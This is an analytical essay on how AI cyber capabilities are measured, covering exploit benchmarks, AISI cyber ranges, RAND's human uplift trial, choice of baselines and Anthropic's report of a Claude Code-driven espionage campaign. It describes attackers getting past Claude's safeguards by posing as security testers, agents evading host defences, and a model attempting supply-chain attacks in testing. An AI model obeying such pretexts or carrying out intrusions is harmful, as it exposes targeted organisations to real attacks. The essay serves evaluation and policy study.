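People who rated GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview had evidence, but it came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved before the model's development was finished. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this checkpoint had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed an attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.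 According to Epoch AI, the newer checkpoint is the one Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If two checkpoints were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 and 3 more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation, but the estimate of how much the model improved is still rough.

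Saturated benchmarks misled people as well. CyberGym tests whether models can crash programs using 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of OpenAI's model, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects that the real maximum is below 95%. All three models are near that maximum, so the two-point win in the headline is very weak evidence of which is better at developing exploits.

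### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two harder benchmarks appeared in May. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses only 41 flaws, all in V8, and leaves on the protections that V8 has in a released browser. It divides exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym records only success or failure, so a model that nearly finishes an exploit scores zero, just like one that never finds the faulty line.

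Each of the nine models that Lee and Brumley tested reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. This was easy because the testers had given them the patch, which ExploitGym withholds. GPT-5.5 built some components of an exploit inside V8's sandbox for 13 flaws and got beyond the sandbox for two. It never ran its own code with the testers' plain test software, but did so once when they replaced that software with OpenAI's coding agent. Mythos Preview ran its own code for 18 flaws. A flaw counted if any of three attempts succeeded, and each attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average.

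A result of 18 to 0 looks very different from ExploitGym's 157 to 120. Part of the explanation is in a follow-up test by Wang and colleagues, who switched the protections back on and reran the tasks that each model had solved:

| ExploitGym target | Mythos Preview, protections off | Mythos Preview, protections on | GPT-5.5, protections off | GPT-5.5, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
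| V8 (185 tasks) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193 tasks) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All (898 tasks) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

On V8, Mythos Preview solved 1.4 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 with the protections off and almost six times as many with them on. The two benchmarks' results are therefore consistent where they overlap. Mythos Preview's advantage is largest on protected browser code, the only kind ExploitBench tests. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better in both conditions, though the numbers are small. The totals in the table support Epoch AI's verdict that Mythos Preview is "much better than GPT-5.5" at exploit development, but someone who runs Linux servers could reasonably worry more about GPT-5.5.

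The table also supports critics who say that ExploitGym's main figures exaggerate the danger to real systems. Mythos Preview failed more than 70% of the tasks it had solved when they were rerun with the protections on. The 45 it still solved are a minimum, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks that the model had failed without protections, and it might have solved some of those on a second attempt. Still, 45 is only 5% of the 898 tasks, compared with 17.5% solved without protections.

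Lee and Brumley warn against reading their results as a rate of successful attacks. They tested each exploit on one fixed build of V8, while a real attacker may not know which version the victim is running and has to avoid detection. Outsiders also cannot check the most important result, Mythos Preview's, because its transcripts are not online. The researchers used that model under an agreement with Anthropic. The transcripts for the eight publicly available models are online.

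### What the maximum score is

Some of ExploitGym's 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit in the required way. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, so they cannot tell which failures were due to the model's limitations. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable, and they may sometimes have been right.

The benchmark's designers privately told Epoch AI that they thought 60% to 70% of the flaws were exploitable with protections off. Epoch AI took 65% as the maximum and rescaled the scores:

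adjusted score = tasks solved / (exploitable share × total tasks)

For Mythos Preview this gives 157 / (0.65 × 898) = 157 / 583.7, or 26.9% instead of 17.5%. GPT-5.5's score rises from 13.4% to 20.6%. Across the designers' range, Mythos Preview's score would be between 29.1% (if 60% are exploitable) and 25.0% (if 70% are). The ratio between the two models' scores stays the same, so the choice of denominator matters little for ranking them. It matters more for judging what share of exploitable flaws a model can turn into attacks, and that figure depends on a private estimate for which nobody has published evidence.

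Epoch AI said in June that its index barely changes with any assumed maximum score of 50% or more, but the assumption matters more as scores rise. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian firm's review of the model that OpenAI released in September, gives the model's ExploitGym score as 42.4%. That is 61% of a 70% maximum, which leaves plenty of room for better models, but 85% of a 50% maximum, which would mean the benchmark is close to saturated.

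### Simulated corporate networks

The Last Ones, the AISI cyber range that Mythos Preview completed, has 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. These averages are more informative than the number of complete runs because they include progress from all ten attempts, including those that failed at step 30.

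AISI acknowledges that the range has no active defenders, lacks common defensive tools, and does not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Critics who object that the range has no defenders are repeating a limit stated in the report, though the objection is fairer against people who cite the result without that limit.

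The institute was equally careful about a failure. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated site with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial controls or show that industrial systems were safe for now.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, some defended by antivirus software or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. GPT-5.5, the best of the six, solved 31.7% of the tasks that begin after a break-in, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. The systems triggered honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have noticed, but they also changed their attacks to get past the defences on individual machines. Defences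 probably lower scores considerably, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody ran the same network with and without them. AISI says it is building ranges with active defenders.

### The trend in task length

AISI's other main evidence is its trend in time horizons, which it estimates are doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with just under threefold at its earlier estimate of eight months.

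AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If every task's length were overstated by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose models progress from 30-minute tasks to 8-hour tasks in 18.8 months, which is four doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the "8-hour" tasks really take an expert 4 hours, there were only three doublings, and the doubling time is 6.3 months. This kind of error is hard to rule out because only six tasks are 8 hours or longer, and few experts have been timed on them.

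The trend has some independent support. METR, a research non-profit, measures the same quantity for software engineering tasks, and AISI calculates that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Errors in timing the cyber tasks could not have caused that result. AISI's own estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. There is good evidence that the doubling time is months rather than years, but whether it is four months or six, for example, still depends heavily on the timing of a few long tasks.

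The method barely works for the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI can tell that both models are well above the old trend but not how far above, because this set has no cyber task longer than 12 hours. AISI can calculate time horizons only with its 2.5-million-token limit, because success rates are too high without it. The limit also changes what the trend measures, since a newer model can get a longer time horizon by solving the same problems with fewer tokens.

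### Small budgets and remembered answers

Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that benchmarks can overstate a model's performance if its training data included the test, and can understate the risk if testers fail to bring out what the model can do.

Weak elicitation can substantially lower a model's score. Wang and colleagues reported 120 successes for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, or 13.4%, while Machine Heart's article gives the same model 233 of 898 tasks, or 25.95%. The scoring rule cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 captured only 210 strings in the original test, even counting those it obtained through the wrong flaw. More time or better prompts are likely explanations, since 36% of its original attempts ran out of time.

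More help does not always raise a score. Lee and Brumley prompted models during the test, for example by telling them to continue when they stopped early. With this help, GPT-5.5 built exploit components for 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because its connection failed more often. Using one set-up for every model is consistent, but it may favour some models over others.

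Contamination has the opposite effect. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, describes a form it calls "known-solution contamination". When a flaw is public, its cause, its patch and a working exploit may be public too. A model still has to make the attack work in the test environment, but nobody can tell how much of its solution came from reasoning and how much from recall.

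ExploitBench changes memory addresses between runs to guard against copying. This defeated 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses. But a model can still have memorised an exploit's general design and fill in new addresses, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

Both kinds of error tend to be larger for newer models, and a tester cannot assume that they cancel. A model trained later has probably seen more published exploits, which makes progress look faster than it is. A newer model also gains more from a larger budget, so a fixed budget makes progress look slower than it is. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks at the end. Testers can measure the effect of a small budget by raising it, but to measure contamination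 they need flaws that became public after the model's training.

Benchmark scores also usually measure a model without its safeguards. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to develop an exploit, 88% of them before the model took any action. The researchers used ordinary prompts and did not try to evade the filters, so the result shows that the benchmark score overstates what a casual user would get, but not that it overstates what a determined one would.

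### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tried to measure contamination when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the flaws in that test were old enough for the model to have read about them, OpenAI built a new set of 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, and treats the gap between the two scores as the measure of how much the age of the flaws matters.

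That reading is too simple, because the two scores appear to use different counting rules. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the 100% combines what Astra achieved over five attempts at each flaw. The 39.0% cannot be the share of new flaws that it exploited, since 39% of 20 is 7.8. It is more likely an average over individual attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, its chance of at least one success in five would be

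1 − 0.61^5 ≈ 0.92

so most of the gap would come from the counting rule. At the other extreme, Astra might exploit the same eight or so flaws almost every time and never the rest, in which case five attempts would hardly help and the gap would be real. The new flaws may also be harder, since ExploitBench consists of flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the results for each flaw.

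There is also direct evidence that Astra relied on memory. Socket says OpenAI itself warns that earlier exposure may have inflated the 100% score, and describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different one. But memory does not explain all of Astra's results. On the recent flaws, it ran its own code far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. The 100% score is therefore poor evidence of Astra's ability, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol looks real.

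Irregular's tests support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish, rose from 27% to 59%. Anthropic had reported 36.7% for Mythos 5 in June, and Irregular told Epoch AI that scores from different developers are comparable. Irregular also ran FrontierCyber, which tests models against real phones, databases and other systems with their defences on. The testers plant no flaws and do not tell the models where to look. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and solved none in the top category.

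FrontierCyber largely avoids contamination, because a flaw that nobody has found cannot be in a model's training data. But its maximum score is harder to determine than ExploitGym's. Because no flaws are planted, Irregular has to estimate each challenge's difficulty in advance, and an unsolved challenge may have no solution. The makers of the systems also update them, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. A model's success can reveal an unpatched flaw, so outsiders have to wait for the details, as they did with Anthropic's showcase.

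## Trials with human participants and the choice of baseline

In its trial for AISI, RAND measured uplift, which benchmarks and cyber ranges do not, and found it mostly insignificant. That result offers limited reassurance, partly because the trial was small and tested the chatbots of 2025.

### Why researchers randomise

People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Suppose AI has no effect on hacking, and experts complete an exercise 60% of the time and novices 10%. If 80% of AI users are experts, compared with 20% of non-users, the users will succeed 50% of the time and the non-users 20%. The difference of 30 percentage points would look like an effect of AI, but it would come entirely from the larger share of experts among the users.

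A randomised trial avoids this by assigning AI access at random. The two groups then have roughly the same mix of skill, motivation and unmeasured traits. If the AI group does better, either AI or luck caused the difference, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce. The gap in success rates is therefore a direct estimate of uplift.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* suggests that a three-day competition on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking, produced the largest "controlled dataset" of its kind, with 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents. The AI teams completed more challenges. But teams registered in one category or the other instead of being assigned at random, and the kind of team that connects an agent to a hacking platform may have been stronger to begin with.

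Randomisation doesn't solve every problem. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. They report that control groups can easily get hold of AI. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses a chatbot, a true uplift of 20 points will look like 16. Participants also know which group they are in, so those without AI may give up sooner. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study worried about whether its laboratory networks were realistic enough.

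### The RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, classed as novices or technical participants. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half did not. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, sequences of linked steps ending in a completed attack. The challenges covered network operations and operating systems as well as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the completion rates don't measure exploit development alone.

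On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither figure was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so it loses the benefit of randomisation. For example, ten strong novices might finish in four hours each without AI. With AI, the same ten might finish in two hours each, and seven weaker novices who would otherwise have failed might finish in six. The average time with AI would then be about 3.6 hours,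 an apparent speed gain of only about 10%, even though the strong novices worked twice as fast. The true effect on speed could therefore be larger than RAND's figures.

The models' safeguards were on, and half of the participants with AI had a request refused. Of those, 40% (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals may have lowered the completion rates as well as slowing participants down.

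### What the trial could have detected

The *power* of a trial is the probability that it will find a statistically significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a trial with *n* people in each group and a success rate of about *p*, the smallest uplift it can detect with that power is roughly

2.8 × √(2 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The multiplier of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance test, and 0.84, for 80% power. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of dangerous capabilities need 95% power, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That raises the multiplier to 3.6.

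RAND's summary doesn't say how many novices took part or how many chains each person attempted. The table below therefore shows three possibilities for these numbers, assuming a success rate near 50%, where the trial is least precise.

| Comparison | People in each group | Detectable with 80% power | Detectable with 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 78 | 22 points | 29 points |
| Novices only, if they were half the sample | 39 | 32 points | 41 points |
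| Novices only, if each person also tried just one chain | 13 | 55 points | 71 points |

For the middle row, suppose that 30% of novices finish the easiest chain without AI. If AI really raised this to 48%, the trial would have had only about a 38% chance of finding a significant effect. The 95% interval around an observed uplift of 18 points would run from about −3 to 39, so the data would be consistent with AI having no effect or more than doubling the share of novices who finish. An insignificant result on this chain would therefore be very weak evidence that uplift is small.

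Whether the uplift is statistically significant depends on the completion rate without AI. If only 5% of novices finished unaided, the interval for the uplift would be about 3 to 33 percentage points, so it would be significant.

The harder chains are more informative, even though an effect there would also not have been statistically significant. Suppose two of the 78 people with AI finished one of them. The true completion rate with AI is then very unlikely to be above 9%, which limits the uplift to about nine percentage points whatever the control group did. If only 26 people with AI attempted the chain and one finished, the limit is about 20%. Either way, the failures are decent evidence that those chatbots did not enable most people of this kind to carry out a difficult attack in a day. They don't rule out a rise from 1% to 5%, which would matter a lot if many people were trying.

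Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim safety use an *equivalence test*, in which they decide in advance how much uplift would be tolerable and then check whether the data exclude anything outside that range. If the limit were ten points, a trial with 39 people in each group would fail the test even if both groups had identical success rates, because the confidence interval would extend about 19 points either way. Just detecting a ten-point uplift with 80% power would take about 390 people in each group, or 780 novices, five times RAND's whole sample. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

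An easier way to gain statistical power is to count how many steps people complete, because a yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish someone who fails at the first step from someone who fails at the last. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift* with 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight simple hacking tasks. Some had code written by AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71).

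The interval excludes zero but ranges from a trivial benefit to a substantial one. A second analysis pooled the effects from the eight tasks and found no significant difference. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a random participant with AI code would outperform a random one without it, where 50% means no effect. The AI group did better in seven of the eight tasks, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference.

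These results are consistent with RAND's, because AI could help novices get one step further without helping many of them finish. RAND's onboarding finding also suggests this. CSIS describes two biology studies that show a similar contrast. In one, AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. Only a finished attack does damage, and a study that measures an early step will often report more uplift than one that measures the finished attack.

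### The choice of baseline

Even a perfectly precise trial would produce different results depending on what the control group was allowed to use. As an invented example, suppose 45% of people complete an attack with a new model.

| What people use instead | Success rate | Uplift from the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no other tools | 10% | 35 points | 4.5 |
| A search engine and ordinary tools | 25% | 20 points | 1.8 |
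| The previous model | 40% | 5 points | 1.1 |

All three uplift figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 35-point figure measures how much the model would help someone who had nothing else. This might matter to an organisation that can cut people off from every other source of help, but it exaggerates the danger to the public, since nearly every would-be attacker has a search engine. The 20-point figure measures how much AI has added to what people could already do, which a legislature needs to know when deciding whether to regulate such models at all.

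The 5 points measure how much this release adds if the previous model stays available. They are the right figure for a developer deciding whether to release another model when the last one is already out. The argument that other models can do the same thing, which was raised in the June 2026 dispute over the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, depends on this baseline. It holds only if attackers can use those other models and the government could not restrict them too.

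Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a large total gain. If four successive models each add 5 points, every developer can truthfully report a small uplift while attackers gain 20 points. A policy that judges each release separately would never trigger a response. A threshold should therefore refer to a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, even if the developer also reports the gain over the previous model. A phrase such as "material uplift" is ambiguous unless it comes with a baseline.

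Most cyber studies have used the internet as the baseline. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment that gave people with varying hacking experience either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. AISI researchers also compared models with web search in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026). Although its headline mentions only the enhancement, Verdict's *AI can enhance capabilities of novice hackers, UK's AI Safety Institute finds* says that AISI reported in February 2024 that models worked faster than web searching but in many cases gave users broadly the same level of information.

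RAND describes its control group as having no AI access. If the control group could use a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, the 18 points for novices correspond to the 20 in the example. If it could not, novices would also have gained part of the 18 points from a search engine.

The internet baseline is becoming harder to maintain because search engines and code editors now have AI built in. Researchers can block those features, but then the control group has worse tools than a real attacker, who would use the features without thinking of them as AI. If researchers leave the features on, they are comparing people who have more AI help with people who have less. Both comparisons are useful, provided researchers state which one they made.

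Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio of the two success rates to the difference between them, and suggest a fivefold increase as an example of an effect that would raise safety concerns. By that standard none of the three comparisons in the table is alarming, although 35 more people in every 100 can carry out the attack. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would meet the standard but add only four attackers per thousand. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made the impossible possible, and say it warrants the highest scrutiny. In a trial like RAND's, where almost nobody finished the harder chains, one lucky participant with AI could produce that result. Publishing both success rates and the number of participants would let readers calculate whichever figure they need.

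### Novices and experts

RAND's trial provides almost no evidence on whether AI helped novices or technical participants more. RAND estimated gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, which fits the idea that AI helps the least able most. But if each tier had 39 people in each group, the 13-point gap between the two estimates has a margin of error of about 31 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues recognise this weakness when they call the trial "limited evidence".

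Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants benefited more. Among people who did tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. If participants were ranked by their scores without AI, part of this improvement probably did not come from AI, because people who score badly due to a bad day or an unlucky task tend to do better next time whatever tools they have.

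Results from the Hack The Box competition point the other way. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. The comparison was not randomised, so it can't show that AI held the weaker teams back, but the pattern is plausible on hard tasks.

The difficulty of a task largely determines who appears to gain from AI. On an easy task, novices might improve from 30% to 50% while experts, already at 95%, have almost no room to improve. On a hard task, novices might stay at zero because they can't tell good advice from bad, while experts improve from 20% to 50%. RAND's 18 and 5 points come from its easiest chain, where such a result is least surprising. Writing an exploit for a modern browser is much harder, so the trial is weak evidence about who would gain most from AI there.

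RAND's technical participants included people with some background in cybersecurity. This choice was not a defect of the trial, because AISI had commissioned a study of lower-skilled attackers. But it would be a mistake to cite the trial as reassurance about states or criminal groups that already employ exploit developers, because they might gain a great deal from a model that is useless to a novice.

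Trials with real experts are hard to run because experts are scarce and their time is expensive. A trial that split twenty experts into two groups could detect only an uplift of about 63 points or more. Researchers can learn more from the same number of experts by having each one do some tasks with AI and others without it, in random order, so that differences in ability largely cancel out. However, an expert may learn something from the AI on one task and apply it to the next.

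Attackers also differ in ways other than skill. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that evaluators often leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit, and that they should specify six attributes beforehand: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND's participants had eight hours. Uplift for a novice with three months and a few thousand dollars could be larger, because they would have more time to learn how to use the model, or smaller, because they would also have more time to learn without it.

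### Safeguards, agents and newer models

A trial with safeguards on measures what people get from the product as sold. That is the right measure for judging the product, but an attacker may bypass the safeguards or use a model without them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working on biology problems, the vast majority of participants with AI did not report difficulty getting past the safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that safeguards will fail in the long term because people will share open models, as they did earlier hacking tools.

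Schneier also says that small open models, especially in groups, are already as good as the leading commercial ones. That is probably too strong, since Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models lag by six months to a year. But even with a year's lag, open models would have caught up with the chatbots in RAND's trial by the second half of 2026, so the refusals that slowed its participants offer little protection against the same capabilities now.

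The larger criticism is that RAND's participants used chatbots, while an agent can carry out the attack itself. Vaccaro and colleagues say an uplift study needs three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether people make the model's results worse. In the biology study, novices with AI beat the control group but did worse than the models alone on many of the tests, perhaps because they didn't rely on the models enough. A trial of novices can therefore understate what someone could do by letting the model work alone.

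Sperisen and colleagues in effect added the AI-alone condition to RAND's trial when they had Claude Code solve the same challenges. One weakness of their test is that RAND researchers, not novices, ran the agent and stepped in when a process hung. Another is that they saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target system. This saved time and money, so at least some of the low times and costs may not reflect work done from scratch. But neither weakness is likely to explain how the agent solved challenges that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve.

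Human trials are still useful, because a person still has to choose a target, get access to a capable model, and profit from the attack without getting caught. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment also has to consider whether attackers would adopt the technology and how much harm they could do with it. A trial with volunteers can't show whether criminals will adopt a tool, but it could show whether novices with an agent can attack an actively defended network, which neither RAND study tested.

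AISI has newer evidence on agents but not on people. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no human help. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI noted that a human steering the agent could improve the results, but did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

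RAND's trial cannot fill that gap. The 2025 chatbots did not help people much, but that is weak evidence about the 2026 models, which can do far more. A clear benefit would have been stronger evidence, because the newer models would very probably help people too. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after several years of practice. Trials also take months, while the task lengths in AISI's benchmarks have been doubling in less than five months.

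Vaccaro and colleagues propose using forecasts to keep up with new models. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. This could work for gradual improvements, but it would need many comparable trials, and cybersecurity has very few. It would also be unreliable when the way people use AI changes. For example, a forecast based on RAND's chatbots would have had no data on novices using a model that runs commands itself.

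## Company reports of AI-run attacks

RAND's volunteers attacked practice systems, but evidence of how real attackers use AI comes largely from AI companies, which can see how people use their models. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Security researchers began to dispute the report within a day, mainly because Anthropic had published little that they could check.

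### The campaign Anthropic described

Anthropic says it detected the group in mid-September 2025. The attackers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The attackers chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then scanned the targets, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted through stolen data. A person had to approve the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic credited Claude with 80 to 90%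 of the work and called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention.

News coverage both overstated and understated the attack's success. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* began by describing the 30 targets as at least 30 breached organisations, while heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Anthropic had prevented the attack.

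### The missing indicators

An *indicator of compromise* is a trace of an attack that lets other defenders recognise it, such as the address of a server the attackers used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that investigators usually publish these indicators so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic published none, so organisations could not use its report to check whether GTG-1002 had attacked them.

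Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he also called the report odd and said he agreed with Jeremy Kirk, another commentator. He suspected that Anthropic left out indicators of compromise because they would show that existing defences could already catch the attack.

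That suspicion is hard to test, but Anthropic says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. If so, some indicators would have been of little use, because the fingerprint of a popular scanner also matches every legitimate tester who runs it. The addresses of the attackers' servers would have been much more useful, because they are specific to the campaign.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the public. This is a reasonable answer for those partners, but it does not help a chemical manufacturer that has no such agreement. The information-hazard argument for hiding unpatched flaws is also weak here, because nobody can learn how to break in from a server address.

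Klein also said he could not divulge everything that pointed to China. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, and the operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence, since they fit any office in that time zone and are easy to fake. The overlap with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence, but nobody can assess it without the indicators.

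Publishing the indicators would have helped to confirm that the intrusions happened and perhaps who was responsible, but it would not have confirmed the 80 to 90% figure, because a server address looks the same whether a person or a model typed the commands. Outsiders would need the logs to check that figure, and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, said he wanted to see them.

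### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic uses its 80 to 90% figure in at least two ways. The full report says Claude carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical" work and humans contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". A blog post with the same title says AI performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign", with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. In *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, PC Gamer noted the change in wording but could not tell whether the meaning had changed too. The two phrases probably should mean different things, because choosing targets and approving exploitation are part of a campaign but not tactical work.

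Anthropic never gives a unit. The percentage could be a share of actions, of time or of skilled labour, and these can be very different. Consider an invented attack that consists of 100 actions:

| Work | Actions | Time an expert would need | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning, trying passwords, sorting stolen files | 90 | 3 hours | Model |
| Developing the exploit | 8 | 20 hours | Human |
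| Approving the next step | 2 | 10 minutes | Human |

The model performs 90% of the actions, but they make up only about 13% of the time an expert would need for all the work. It provides no uplift in exploit development, because the human would have written the same exploit without it. If ordinary software could have done the 90 routine actions just as well, the model also adds almost nothing to the rest of the attack.

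Anthropic describes one sequence in which Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make someone else's server send requests, and then wrote and tested an exploit for it. Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. But this type of flaw is well known, and Anthropic says the campaign made minimal use of advanced exploit development. The example is some evidence that Claude could exploit a familiar kind of web flaw in late 2025, but little evidence of how it would do against harder targets, such as the protected browser code in ExploitBench.

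The times in that example do not explain the percentage either, since they put the human's share of the total between about 1% and 14%, mostly below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic reports. Anthropic says it based its estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. These can show that nobody was typing each command, but ordinary scanning software also works faster than a person. Anthropic's blog post also overstated the tempo at first, by a factor of hundreds. It claimed thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

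The percentage also depends on whether it includes the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and said humans did. Suppose the framework took 400 hours to build, and each target then took one hour of human work and 30 hours' worth of work by the model. Humans would have done 93% of the total work after one target, 32% after 30 targets, and 7% after 300. An attack could therefore be mostly human at first and mostly automated later without any change in the model.

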